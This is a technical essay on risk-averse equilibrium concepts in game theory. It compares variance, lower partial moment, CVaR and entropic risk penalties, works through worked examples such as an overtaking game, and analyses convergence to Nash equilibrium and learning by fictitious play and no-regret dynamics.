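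In the asset game, two investors with equal wealth each choose one of 100 portfolios of ten assets. One of five states determines the assets' returns. An asset's price is the total amount the investors put into it, so each investor does best with high-return assets that the other has put little into. The threshold τ is the expected return of a randomly chosen portfolio. DRAE greatly reduced downside risk and left the variance almost unchanged. RAE reached a very low variance, but its downside risk again rose with γ because its portfolios had steady returns that were mostly below τ.

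For example, suppose τ = 3. A portfolio that always returns 2 has no variance but a lower partial moment of 1. A portfolio that returns 3 or 10 with equal probability has a variance of 12.25 and a lower partial moment of zero. A sufficiently cautious RAE investor puts most of the money in the first portfolio.

In the third game, two firms choose which products to develop for several groups of customers. A firm's payoff depends on how much each group values its products, what they cost to develop and what its rival offers. As γ rose, DRAE reduced both variance and downside risk. RAE also reduced variance, but its lower partial moment, a measure of downside risk, reached 21,396 at the highest γ. DRAE's average advantage was still only 7 per cent, possibly because RAE's worst results fell outside the range of expected rewards shared by the two methods.

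These results are good evidence that low variance can hide serious downside risk. They are weaker evidence for DRAE, because it minimises an approximation of the quantity used to score it, and Slumbers and colleagues did not compare it with CVaR, entropic risk or semideviation. All the games are single-shot with known payoffs, so the tests don't cover players that act repeatedly or learn their policies by trial and error. Slumbers and colleagues leave those extensions to future work.

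### Choosing the threshold and the degree

A low threshold can lead DRAE players to take more risks than a higher one would. In the overtaking game with d = 2, trembles of 1 per cent and τ = 0, a driver who stays in lane never falls short of the threshold, because the worst reward for staying is 0. If the driver overtakes with probability p against someone who pulls out only by mistake, the lower partial moment is 25p². A small p adds almost no risk, so the driver keeps overtaking more often than the tremble requires until γ reaches 28.7. With τ = 5, staying also falls short when the other driver pulls out, and any overtaking increases the shortfall. The drivers then reach the fair outcome once γ exceeds 2.6, compared with 1.97 under RAE.

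A very high threshold can also encourage gambling. Suppose the other driver pulls out one time in ten and τ is 40, more than any reward in the game. The lower partial moment is then 1,262.5 for staying and 1,170 for overtaking, because staying guarantees a large shortfall. Under DRAE this driver overtakes at least 60 per cent of the time, however large γ is. When τ is above every reward and d = 2, the lower partial moment equals the variance plus the square of the gap between τ and the mean, and if τ is high enough, the gap matters more than the variance.

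Slumbers and colleagues report the opposite trend in their synthetic game, where thresholds of up to 100 made players more conservative and lowered their expected reward. This is hard to reconcile with the true lower partial moment, because if rewards are close to zero and τ is 100, raising the mean by 1 cuts the penalty by about 200. The transpose and dual matrices are exact when every reward is below τ, so the rho method may explain the discrepancy.

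The penalty also depends on the degree d. At d = 0, only the probability of falling short counts, so a loss of 1 incurs the same penalty as a loss of 1,000. (The players in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games* also ignore the size of losses, because they choose the action most likely to give the highest payoff. Against someone who pulls out one time in ten, they would overtake however large the loss from a blocked road was.) At d = 1, each unit of shortfall counts equally, so with τ = 0 the player weighs losses 1 + γ times as heavily as gains. At d = 2, halving a shortfall cuts its penalty by three quarters.

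Most people may not have a d above 1. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, estimated d for 224 managers in North America and Europe from hypothetical choices, such as one between losing $10 for certain and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. When the possible losses were not ruinous, 71 per cent of the managers were risk-seeking below the target, which corresponds to a d below 1. For 75 of them, the researchers then introduced losses that could bankrupt the firm, and 64 per cent switched to risk-averse choices. A d above 1 therefore describes people facing ruin better than it describes people facing ordinary losses. A designer can still choose it for a program, on the grounds that large losses are disproportionately harmful.

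Slumbers and colleagues tried degrees from 1.5 to 4 and found that a higher d gave a lower risk when averaged across all these degrees. This is not a strong reason to choose a high d, because when shortfalls are larger than 1, the highest degrees produce the largest numbers and dominate the average. The average therefore favours a player that minimises a high-degree moment.

### Semideviation and CVaR as alternatives

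CVaR is closely related to the lower partial moment with d = 1. If α is the worst fraction of outcomes, CVaR is the maximum over z of

z − (1/α) E[max(0, z − R)].

The average in this formula is a lower partial moment with threshold z, so maximising over z chooses the threshold automatically. In the earlier gamble of 20 or −50, the best z for the worst fifth is 20, which gives 20 − 7/0.2 = −15, as before. The designer chooses a fraction instead of a target, which is easier when nobody knows what reward to expect. However, CVaR depends only on the average outcome within the worst fraction, not on how losses are spread within it. A gamble that pays −15 one time in five and 20 otherwise has the same CVaR, but with τ = 0 and d = 2 its lower partial moment is 45, compared with 250 for the original.

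CVaR at any single fraction does not capture everything a risk-averse player might care about. According to *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018), one gamble second-order dominates another exactly when its CVaR is at least as high at every fraction.

Semideviation doesn't need a target or a fraction. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the semideviation and CVaR penalties unchanged. With a fixed target τ, the same change can lift every reward above τ and remove the penalty. The semideviation and CVaR penalties also scale with the rewards, so the same γ works whether rewards are in cents or dollars. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) calls measures with this scaling property coherent. Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, so its β has to change with the units.

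Gangwani and Sinha define games directly with semideviation or CVaR. With γ between 0 and 1, each player's objective is concave, so equilibria exist without a matrix of co-moments. Finding an approximate equilibrium is in the same class of hard problems as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. But in some two-player games, all exact equilibria have irrational probabilities, which never happens in ordinary two-player games with rational payoffs.

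Another advantage of these measures is that they have already been studied as penalties in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) covers semivariance, semideviation and the gap between the mean and CVaR.

In games with many moves, anyone using DRAE must also decide whether to apply τ to each reward or to the total. If it applies to the total, a player that has already earned 50 can ignore a loss of 40 when τ is 0, so the same player takes more risks after a good start than after a bad one. Entropic risk doesn't depend on past winnings in this way. *Finding equilibria* (2025) studies games with many moves and chance events in which each player has its own level of entropic risk aversion, and proves that an equilibrium exists if no reward is negative. But no algorithm can decide in general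 whether there is an equilibrium that keeps every player's risk-adjusted value within a chosen range.

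## What happens as the risk weight goes to zero

When γ is zero, the players in all these equilibria care only about expected reward. Slumbers and colleagues therefore call the return to Nash equilibrium as γ approaches zero trivial in their paper on DRAE. This is true at γ = 0, apart from a complication with trembles, but showing that equilibria with a small positive γ are close to Nash equilibria requires a proof. The converse, that every Nash equilibrium has risk-averse equilibria close to it, is false in some games.

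### How much average reward a cautious player gives up

In an approximate Nash equilibrium with error e, no player can raise its expected reward by more than e by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the players are in an equilibrium with risk weight γ. Let u be one player's expected reward and ρ its risk, and let u′ and ρ′ be the same quantities after that player switches to another strategy. The switch can't improve the player's objective, so

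u′ − γρ′ ≤ u − γρ, and therefore u′ − u ≤ γ(ρ′ − ρ).

Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest values of the risk measure in the game. The right-hand side is then at most γR, so every risk-averse equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of at most γR. The proof requires only that R is finite, so the result holds regardless of whose randomness counts as risk and whether the objective is concave.

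Conversely, in a Nash equilibrium u′ − u is at most zero, so no switch can raise a player's risk-adjusted objective by more than γR. Both results are cases of a more general fact about similar games. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves that if the payoffs of two games differ by at most e, any equilibrium of one is an approximate equilibrium of the other, with an error of at most 2e. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) uses a similar result for games whose payoffs must be estimated from simulations.

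If a reward always lies in an interval of width D, its variance is at most D²/4. Rewards in the overtaking game run from −50 to 20, so R is 70²/4 = 1,225. Once γ exceeds 0.057, the bound is larger than 70, the full range of rewards, and so rules nothing out. The values of γ in published experiments are often too large for the bound to be informative. Slumbers and colleagues tested RAE with γ = 0.1 and 0.5 in coordination games with payoffs between −10 and 15, where the bound is already about 16 at γ = 0.1. If the penalty is instead the gap between the mean and CVaR, R is at most D, so a player with γ = 0.01 loses at most 1 per cent of the range of rewards.

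### Limits of risk-averse equilibria

The bound also implies that if a sequence of risk weights falls to zero, and we pick one equilibrium for each weight so that the equilibria converge to some profile, then that profile is a Nash equilibrium. At each of these equilibria, a player who switches strategy alone gains at most γR in expected reward. Expected reward in a matrix game is a continuous function of the players' probabilities, so this inequality still holds in the limit, where γR is zero and no player can raise their expected reward by switching alone.

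The set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded, so every sequence of profiles has a convergent subsequence. Therefore, for any chosen distance, every risk-averse equilibrium (RAE) lies within that distance of some Nash equilibrium once γ is small enough. Otherwise, some sequence of RAEs with γ going to zero would stay at least that far from every Nash equilibrium, yet have a subsequence converging to one. If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, its RAEs converge to it. Since an RAE exists for every γ, every game has at least one Nash equilibrium that is a limit of RAEs as γ goes to zero.

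An equilibrium at a large γ may still have no counterpart at small γ. The fair outcome of the overtaking game, for example, requires a γ of at least about 1.97 with trembles of 1 per cent. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, found a similar pattern in games where players don't know their exact payoffs and plan for the worst case. As the uncertainty vanishes, equilibria converge smoothly to Nash equilibria under certain regularity conditions. But with enough uncertainty, a market with two competing firms can have several equilibria, some of them asymmetric, although the game without uncertainty has a single symmetric one.

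### The path in the overtaking game

Suppose the drivers have an aggregate variance penalty and do not tremble. If one driver overtakes with probability p and the other with probability q, the first driver's objective is

5 − 5q + p(15 − 65q) − γq(1 − q)(5 + 65p)².

This is concave in p, so p is a best response if the derivative with respect to p is zero. In a symmetric equilibrium both drivers overtake with the same probability y, which gives

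15 − 65y = 650γy(1 − y)(1 + 13y).

The left side is the average advantage of overtaking over staying, and the right side is the penalty for the extra risk. For each γ, the equation has one solution between 0 and 3/13, and none above 3/13, because the left side is negative there.

| γ | Chance of overtaking | Chance of a blocked road | Average reward | Most a driver could gain on average by switching | Bound, 1,225γ |
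|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 0.6% | 5.38 | 9.00 | 122.5 |
| 0.01 | 18.1% | 3.3% | 4.68 | 2.65 | 12.25 |
| 0.001 | 22.4% | 5.0% | 3.98 | 0.34 | 1.225 |
| 0 | 23.1% | 5.3% | 3.85 | 0 | 0 |

For small γ, the chance of overtaking is about 3/13 − 7.1γ. As γ approaches zero, the drivers become less cautious and earn less on average. If both must overtake with the same probability, they earn the most at 1/13, or 7.7 per cent, and drivers with γ = 0.1 come very close to it. Each of these drivers could earn 9 more by always overtaking, but is too cautious to do so.

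### Nash equilibria that disappear

The converse fails in a simple game with three players. Two of them play matching pennies, and the third chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a bet that pays 2 if the first player shows heads and 0 otherwise. In every Nash equilibrium, the first two players each show heads half the time. The bet then pays 1 on average, so the third player is indifferent, and every mixture of the two options is part of a Nash equilibrium.

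When all three players have an aggregate variance penalty with weight γ, the first two still choose heads and tails with equal probability, because one wants to match and the other wants to avoid a match. If the third player takes the bet with probability x, its average reward is 1 + x when the first player shows heads and 1 − x otherwise. The variance is x², so its objective is 1 − γx², and its only best response for any positive γ is the sure payment. The game without the penalty has infinitely many Nash equilibria, but only the one with the sure payment remains in the limit as γ goes to zero.

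A tiny risk penalty does not always break ties in favour of the safest strategy. In the overtaking game, if the other driver overtakes with probability 3/13, all strategies have the same average and staying in lane has the lowest variance, so the best response for any positive γ is never to overtake. Yet as γ goes to zero, the equilibrium probability of overtaking approaches 3/13 rather than zero, because the other driver's behaviour also changes. When each driver overtakes slightly less than 3/13 of the time, overtaking is better on average for the other by about 462γ, which exactly offsets the penalty for the extra risk. In the betting game, the third player's choice doesn't affect the others, so they have no reason to adjust.

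### When a Nash equilibrium survives

The implicit function theorem is one way to show that an equilibrium persists when γ is small. At γ = 0, the mixed equilibrium of the overtaking game solves two equations, 15 − 65q = 0 and 15 − 65p = 0. The matrix of their derivatives with respect to p and q has a determinant of −65², which is not zero. The theorem therefore guarantees exactly one nearby solution for every small γ, and this solution moves smoothly as γ changes. An equilibrium is regular if this determinant is not zero and every unused action is strictly worse than the actions in use. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* (2020) contains a version of this argument for zero-sum games with continuous strategies. Adding a risk penalty usually makes a game no longer zero-sum, but the implicit function theorem still applies because it doesn't require a zero-sum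 game.

The implicit function theorem needs smooth objectives, but CVaR and some lower partial moments have kinks. A more general test uses the index, an integer assigned to each connected set of equilibria. The indices in any game add up to 1. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2023) explains that a connected set of equilibria survives every small change to the players' best-response rules if and only if its index is not zero. Like Kakutani's theorem, this result requires any mixture of two best responses to be a best response, so it covers action-dependent risk aversion and aggregate risk aversion with a convex risk measure, but not a penalty on total variance.

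Each pure equilibrium of the overtaking game has index 1 and the mixed one has index −1, so all three survive. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) shows that the index is nonzero if the players use all their actions and the matrix of derivatives is non-singular.

In the betting game, the Nash equilibria form a single line with an index of 1, so any small enough change in payoffs leaves an equilibrium on or near the line, but the index doesn't determine where. Govindan and colleagues prove that, for any chosen point on such a line, adding duplicate strategies and slightly changing the payoffs can make that point the only equilibrium. The sure payment is thus no more robust than the other points. It survives because the change here is a dislike of variance. If the third player slightly preferred variance instead, only the bet would survive.

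Even an isolated Nash equilibrium can disappear when γ becomes positive. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both get 1 if they both choose A, and both get 0 if their choices differ. If both choose B, a fair coin decides whether each of them wins or loses 1. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to A gets 0 for certain instead of 0 on average, and no other Nash equilibria are nearby. But for any positive γ, a player prefers the certain 0 to the coin flip, so there is no risk-averse equilibrium near this one. Its index is 0, because the indices of the game's equilibria sum to 1 and the equilibrium in which both choose A has index 1.

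For almost all payoffs, a game has finitely many Nash equilibria, each with an index of 1 or −1. Under aggregate risk aversion, each of them therefore has a risk-averse equilibrium near it when the penalty is small enough. Exceptions require exact ties between average rewards, which are unlikely if payoffs come from measurements but common when someone writes the payoff table by hand in round numbers.

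### How small is small enough

When two actions have nearly equal average rewards, γ may have to be very small before strategies resemble a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the bet in the three-player game pays 2.02 instead of 2. It now averages 1.01, so in the only Nash equilibrium the third player always takes it. With a variance penalty, the third player takes the bet with probability 0.0049/γ, or always if this number exceeds 1. At γ = 0.1 the player takes it only 5 per cent of the time, which is almost the opposite of the Nash strategy but gives up less than 0.01 in average reward. At γ = 0.01 the player takes it about half the time.

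*A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) warns that an approximate equilibrium need not have an exact one nearby. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even with three players who all receive the same payoff, the error may have to be doubly exponentially small, on the scale of 1/2^(2ⁿ), before an approximate equilibrium is sure to be close to an exact one. These worst cases don't specifically involve risk penalties, but they mean that a designer can't use the convergence proof to choose γ. The designer has to compute the equilibria or rely only on the bound on rewards.

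### Different risk measures near zero

Every bounded risk measure leads back to Nash equilibria, but along different paths. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* gives an expansion of entropic risk for β close to zero:

mean + (β/2) × variance + (β²/6) × third central moment + smaller terms.

A player with a small negative β behaves almost like one with a variance penalty and γ = −β/2. If two options have the same mean and variance, the player with the variance penalty is indifferent between them, but the player with entropic risk prefers the one with the larger third central moment. This moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when there are a few unusually good outcomes.

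A smaller γ shrinks the lower partial moment and CVaR penalties without changing which outcomes count toward them, so neither becomes a variance penalty. The table shows the chance of overtaking in the symmetric equilibrium under aggregate risk aversion.

| γ | Variance | Entropic risk, β = −2γ | Lower partial moment, τ = 0, d = 2 | Gap between mean and CVaR, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
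| 0.01 | 18.1% | 17.7% | 20.0% | 22.3% |
| 0.001 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.7% | 23.0% |

All four columns approach 23.1 per cent, because the mixed equilibrium is regular. The columns for variance and entropic risk come together well before that. (The other two don't measure risk in comparable units, so the differences in level mean little.)

In games with ties, the choice of risk measure can change the limit. In the original betting game, a third player who dislikes only shortfalls below zero sees no risk in a bet that pays 2 or 0, so every mixture remains an equilibrium for every γ. If τ is 1 and d is above 1, only choosing the sure payment remains an equilibrium.

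### Total variance and missing equilibria

When the penalty covers a player's own randomness, a game may have no equilibria for positive γ, leaving no limit to take. Crawford's matching game with prizes of 1 and 2 has no equilibrium for any positive γ, however small. At γ = 0 it has one, in which Row plays U and Column plays L, each two-thirds of the time.

This matters little in practice because rewards are bounded. At the Nash equilibrium, Row's actions have the same mean reward, but the variance is 2/9 for U and 4/9 for Row's mixture. Row can therefore raise its objective by switching to U, but only by 2γ/9, which is about 0.002 when γ = 0.01.

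Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs is an even better approximation. Its probabilities make all the actions in use equally good after the penalty, so their means differ by at most γ times the range of their variances. If the players actually randomise with these probabilities, each loses only γ times the variance of those means. For small γ, this loss is roughly proportional to γ³.

### Trembles and the order of limits

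If players tremble and the minimum probability ε of each action stays fixed as the risk weight γ goes to zero, the limit may not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. It is an equilibrium of a restricted game in which players must play every action with probability at least ε.

The mixed equilibrium of the overtaking game is unaffected, because 3/13 is well above any plausible ε, but the pure equilibria change. With ε = 0.01, one driver overtakes 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. The more cautious driver's occasional overtaking lowers their reward by 0.49 on average, a loss they would avoid if they could. In a game with k actions per player and rewards in an interval of width D, the total error is at most γR + (k − 1)εD. The tremble term, (k − 1)εD, can be large when there are many actions. For example, if each of 100 actions must have a probability of at least 0.001,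 a player uses actions other than its favourite at least 9.9 per cent of the time.

Selten's remedy was to let the trembles vanish too. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of the restricted games as ε goes to zero. If the coin toss is removed from the game with actions A and B, both players get 0 when both choose B. This is still a Nash equilibrium, but not a perfect one, because A is better if there is any chance that the other player chooses A by mistake. A risk penalty without trembles doesn't eliminate this equilibrium, because a predictable opponent creates no risk. Limits of risk-averse equilibria therefore need not be perfect.

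If γ and ε both go to zero, the result can depend on which falls faster. Suppose a player chooses between a sure payoff of 1 and a bet on a fair coin. The bet pays 2 or 0, except that it always pays 2 if another player makes a mistake, which happens with probability ε. The bet then averages 1 + ε, and its variance is close to 1. With a variance penalty, the player takes the bet with probability of about ε/(2γ), if this is within the allowed range.

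- If γ falls much faster than ε, the player ends up always taking the bet, as in a perfect equilibrium.
- If γ falls much more slowly than ε, the player ends up always taking the sure payment.
- If the two remain equal, the player takes the bet half the time.

Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2022) faced the same problem in *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria*, where they designed an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games with many moves. They add an artificial penalty to make the equilibrium unique and require every action to have a minimum probability. To reach a perfect equilibrium, they make the penalty vanish faster than the minimum probability.

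The fair outcome of the overtaking game doesn't survive in either order, because the γ it requires grows as trembles become rarer.

### Comparison with vanishing errors

Quantal response equilibrium also approaches Nash equilibrium as a parameter goes to zero, and much the same proof applies. Each player in effect maximises expected reward plus 1/λ times the entropy of its strategy, where entropy measures how evenly the strategy spreads its probability and a high λ means few errors. With k actions, entropy ranges from 0 to log k, so the equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium in which no player can gain more than (log k)/λ by changing strategy. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proved that as errors vanish, these equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria. They also showed that in almost all games the model selects a single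 Nash equilibrium.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so a player who makes errors favours mixing whatever the payoffs are, whereas a variance penalty favours mixing only if it reduces risk. In the betting game, the third player's options have the same average payoff, so a third player who makes errors chooses each half the time, however rare the errors become. Vanishing errors therefore lead to the even mixture, while a vanishing variance penalty leads to the sure payment. Vanishing trembles rule out none of the third player's choices, because the first two players still play evenly and the third stays indifferent.

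In the overtaking game, both approaches have a symmetric equilibrium in which the probability of overtaking tends to 3/13, or about 23 per cent. Drivers who make errors overtake more often than this, 34 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1 and 25 per cent when λ is 1, while cautious drivers overtake less often. This fits the results of Slumbers and colleagues, who computed the game's quantal response equilibria at many error rates and found that most had high variance and a risk of large losses.

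Vanishing errors can also eliminate Nash equilibria that a variance penalty preserves. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) studies the minority game, in which three players each choose one of two sides and a player who is alone on a side wins. If two players choose opposite sides, the third loses either way and can mix in any proportion. As errors vanish, only the even mixture can remain. A variance penalty does not affect the third player, who faces no risk because the other two are predictable. If winning pays 1 and γ is below one half, the other two also keep their sides, so every mixture remains.

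Limits of quantal response equilibria need not be perfect either. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) relies on a variant with explicit trembles, whose limits are always perfect.

The players in an RQE are risk-averse and prone to error, so their equilibrium has two parameters that can go to zero. If only the risk aversion goes to zero, Mazumdar and colleagues' model becomes ordinary quantal response equilibrium. If both go to zero, the limit can depend on their ratio. In the betting game with a variance penalty, the third player maximises (1/λ) × entropy − γx², where x is again the probability of taking the bet. x is close to one half when γ is much smaller than 1/λ, and close to zero when γ is much larger. If the two are equal, x is about 34 per cent, however small they become.

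## Whether agents can learn these equilibria

An equilibrium is of little use to a designer if the agents can't find it. Even for risk-neutral players, nobody knows a method that quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game, and simple learning rules can cycle forever. Mazumdar and colleagues argue that a risk penalty can make learning easier, even though it complicates each player's objective, provided that the agents also choose imperfectly. The negative results apply to risk-averse agents who always choose a best response.

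### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy, and plays a best response to them. The player doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs. For risk-neutral players, the frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player games with two actions each. However, Lloyd Shapley found a two-player game with three actions each in which the frequencies cycle.

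Slumbers and colleagues compute an RAE using stochastic fictitious play, in which a player can respond to the frequencies with a mixed strategy and draw its next action from it. If the frequencies converge, their limit must be an RAE. Once they are nearly constant, each player keeps drawing from strategies close to its best responses to the limit. Any mixture of best responses is also a best response, so the player's long-run frequencies are a best response to the opponent's.

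This argument doesn't show that the frequencies will converge. The standard convergence theorems for stochastic fictitious play cover penalties that depend only on a player's own strategy, such as entropy. A variance penalty also depends on the opponent's strategy, so those theorems don't directly apply. A very small γ also hardly changes the players' best responses, so it can't be relied on to stop a cycle like Shapley's.

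Even when learning converges, it may not reach the equilibrium a designer wants. With γ = 0.1 and no trembles, the overtaking game has an RAE in which each driver overtakes 8 per cent of the time. Suppose one driver believes that the other overtakes 9 per cent of the time. Its best response falls to about 5.5 per cent, and the other driver's best response to that is to overtake 18 per cent of the time. Their strategies continue to diverge until one driver always overtakes and the other never does. The fair outcome, in which both stay in lane, is easier to learn. If the drivers are cautious enough for it to be an equilibrium, staying in lane is each driver's best response to any belief about the other, so they reach it wherever they start.

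### Fictitious play with other risk measures

Liang and colleagues study players with action-dependent risk aversion. They prove that fictitious play converges in two-by-two games under a mild condition. The condition is that, as the opponent's frequency of one action rises from 0 to 1, the player's preferred action switches only finitely many times, and the player strictly prefers one action at each end.

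Under many risk measures, as under expected reward, a player switches actions at most once as the other player's frequency of an action rises. In the overtaking game, a driver with an action-dependent variance penalty and γ = 0.1 overtakes if the other driver has done so less than 2.8 per cent of the time, and otherwise stays. The threshold for a risk-neutral driver is 23 per cent. Entropic risk also gives a single threshold. Under CVaR, a player can be indifferent over an interval of frequencies, and Liang and colleagues prove convergence in that case for players who always break the tie in the same way.

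A player who penalises semivariance may switch preferred actions several times as the opponent plays L more often. Suppose U pays 1 against L and 0 against R, while D pays 0.22 against L and 0.02 against R. With γ = 5, the player prefers D if the opponent plays L less than 3 per cent of the time, U between 3 and 17 per cent, D between 17 and 80 per cent, and U above 80 per cent. Fictitious play still converges despite these switches.

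The proof first considers a continuous-time version, in which beliefs change smoothly. Two frequencies describe the state of learning, so we can plot it as a point in a square. The switching thresholds divide the square into rectangles. Within a rectangle neither player changes action, so the point moves in a straight line towards one corner of the square. This motion shrinks the area of any region. A path therefore can't return to its starting point, because the motion would carry the region enclosed by the path onto itself, leaving its area unchanged. A separate argument shows that the small overshoots of the step-by-step process don't prevent convergence.

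The theorem is about frequencies, and actual play can be much worse than they suggest. Suppose two drivers with the 2.8 per cent threshold start with the same beliefs. They see the same history, so they always make the same choice and block the road whenever they overtake. Their frequencies converge to a mixed equilibrium in which independent drivers would block the road less than once in a thousand rounds and earn 5.2 on average, but these drivers block it 2.8 per cent of the time and earn only about 3.5.

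### A cycle caused by CVaR

Convergence can fail as soon as one player has a third action. With help from the AI model GPT-6.0 Astra, Liang and colleagues found an example in which Row maximises CVaR over the worst fifth of outcomes and Column is risk-neutral.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | −1, −2 | 2, −7 |

Column's best response is L if Row plays U less than 2/3 of the time, M if Row plays U between 2/3 and 5/7 of the time, and R if Row plays U more often than that. The trouble comes from Row, whose preferred action changes three times while Column keeps playing L. During this time, the probability Row assigns to L rises, and the probabilities it assigns to M and R fall but stay in a ratio of 23 to 7.

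| Believed chance of L | CVaR of U | CVaR of D | Row's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −1.17 | −1.00 | D |
| 73% | −0.95 | −1.00 | U |
| 78% | −0.77 | −0.53 | D |
| 85% | 1.73 | 1.03 | U |

At first, M alone fills the worst fifth for D, so the value of D stays at −1 while U improves as R becomes rarer. Then M becomes too rare to fill D's worst fifth, and D improves quickly because its next-worst payoff is 2. Finally, L enters the worst fifth for both actions, and U improves more because its payoff against L is 9, while D's is 5. Expected reward is linear in the belief, so a risk-neutral Row could switch at most once on such a path, and here it would play U throughout.

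These reversals keep Row's share of U low enough for Column to continue with L. Eventually Row plays U long enough to raise its share above 2/3. Column switches to M and then to R, and the growing risk of R leads Row to switch back to D. Column then returns to M and then to L, and both players' frequencies return exactly to their starting values. Because old observations keep accumulating, each cycle takes four times as long as the last.

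The cycle stays far from equilibrium. In the game's only equilibrium, Row plays U with probability 5/7, and Column plays M with probability 14/15 and R with probability 1/15. Column never plays L in equilibrium, but L makes up between 67 and 89 per cent of Column's past actions throughout the cycle.

Liang and colleagues prove that this cycle exists in continuous time. They leave open whether the step-by-step process also cycles and how many starting points lead to a cycle. They also prove that, except in games with certain ties, fictitious play converges in games of this size if the player with two actions is risk-neutral or uses entropic risk. This holds even if the player with more actions uses CVaR or a variance penalty. Comparing two actions by entropic risk means comparing two averages, so the choice depends on a single weighted sum of the opponent's frequencies. The learning process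 then fits in a plane again, and the area argument works.

### Adding imperfect choice

A best response can jump from one action to another after a tiny change in belief. In an RQE, players respond smoothly because they pay a cost for making their strategy too one-sided. If p is the player's strategy and q the opponent's, the player maximises

(the minimum over distributions d of: average reward if the opponent plays d + D(d, q)) − η ν(p).

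The part in brackets is aggregate risk aversion in its adversary form, where D is the penalty for distorting the opponent's strategy. The regulariser ν(p) is smallest when the player chooses all its actions equally often. Its weight η is zero for a perfect maximiser and grows as the player's choices become more random.

With the regulariser Σ p log p, η corresponds to 1/λ in ordinary quantal response equilibrium, and the probability of an inferior action falls exponentially as the loss from choosing it grows. The log-barrier regulariser, −Σ log p, where the sum is over the player's actions, makes mistakes more common because the probability of a very bad action is about η divided by the loss. When η = 1, an action with a loss of 15 has a probability of about 6 per cent.

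Mazumdar and colleagues turn each player's imaginary adversary, which chooses d, into a player, so a two-player game becomes a four-player game. A player can simulate its own adversary without knowing the opponent's payoffs. An equilibrium of the four-player game gives an RQE of the original game, and every RQE arises this way.

All four then use any no-regret learning rule. A player's regret is the extra average payoff it would have earned from the best single fixed strategy in hindsight, and under a no-regret rule this shrinks to zero. Repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that raises one's own payoff is one such rule. When everyone learns this way, the history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed strategy. This is normally a weak requirement, and such an equilibrium can even include strictly dominated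 actions. In the four-player game, however, the players' average strategies form a true equilibrium if

η₁η₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂,

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are numbers that depend on the players' risk measures. The condition doesn't mention the rewards, so a designer who chooses suitable parameters once can use them in every two-player game.

### Why the averages are an equilibrium

Let F₁ be the first player's payoff in the four-player game and G₁ its adversary's:

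F₁ = (average reward if the opponent plays d₁) + D₁(d₁, p₂) − η₁ν(p₁)

G₁ = −(average reward if the opponent plays d₁) − D₁(d₁, p₂) + ξ₁ν(p₂).

The adversary doesn't control p₂, so the last term of G₁ doesn't affect its choices. That term is there for the proof, which has three steps.

First, because regret has vanished, the first player's average payoff over the history is at least what any fixed strategy would have earned. For a fixed strategy, F₁ is convex in the other players' choices if D₁ is jointly convex. A convex function's average value is at least its value at the average input, so the first player also did at least as well as any fixed strategy would do against the others' average strategies. The same argument works for the adversary if −D₁(d₁, p₂) + ξ₁ν(p₂) is convex in p₂, and ξ₁ is defined as the smallest number that makes it convex. So each of the four players earns, on average,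 at least what they would earn if everyone played their average strategy.

Second, the rewards and distortion costs cancel when we add a player's payoff to its adversary's:

F₁ + G₁ = ξ₁ν(p₂) − η₁ν(p₁), and likewise F₂ + G₂ = ξ₂ν(p₁) − η₂ν(p₂).

If the first pair has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted total is concave if wη₁ ≥ (1 − w)ξ₂ and (1 − w)η₂ ≥ wξ₁. Some w satisfies both conditions exactly when η₁η₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂. The average of a concave function is at most its value at the average, so for such a w, the weighted total of the four average payoffs is at most its value when everyone plays their average strategy.

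Third, no individual payoff can be below its value at the average strategies, and the total payoff can't be above its value there, so each payoff must equal its value at the average strategies. By the first step, no player can then improve on its average strategy when the others play theirs.

### What the condition demands

For entropic risk, the distortion cost is D(d, q) = (1/|β|) Σ dⱼ log(dⱼ/qⱼ). With a log-barrier, the terms of −D(d, q) + ξν(q) that involve q are

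Σ (dⱼ/|β| − ξ) log qⱼ.

The logarithm is concave, so this sum is convex only if no bracket is positive. The adversary can set any dⱼ as high as 1, so ξ = 1/|β|. The condition becomes η₁η₂ ≥ 1/(|β₁||β₂|), or η ≥ 1/|β| if the players have the same parameters.

Less risk-averse players must therefore choose more randomly. Extremely risk-averse players can choose almost perfectly, and their play approaches the strategy with the best worst-case outcome, which is already known to be easy to compute. Approaching a Nash equilibrium requires both β and η to go to zero, which violates the condition. The guarantee therefore establishes that a different kind of equilibrium is easy to learn, while Nash equilibrium remains as hard to find as before.

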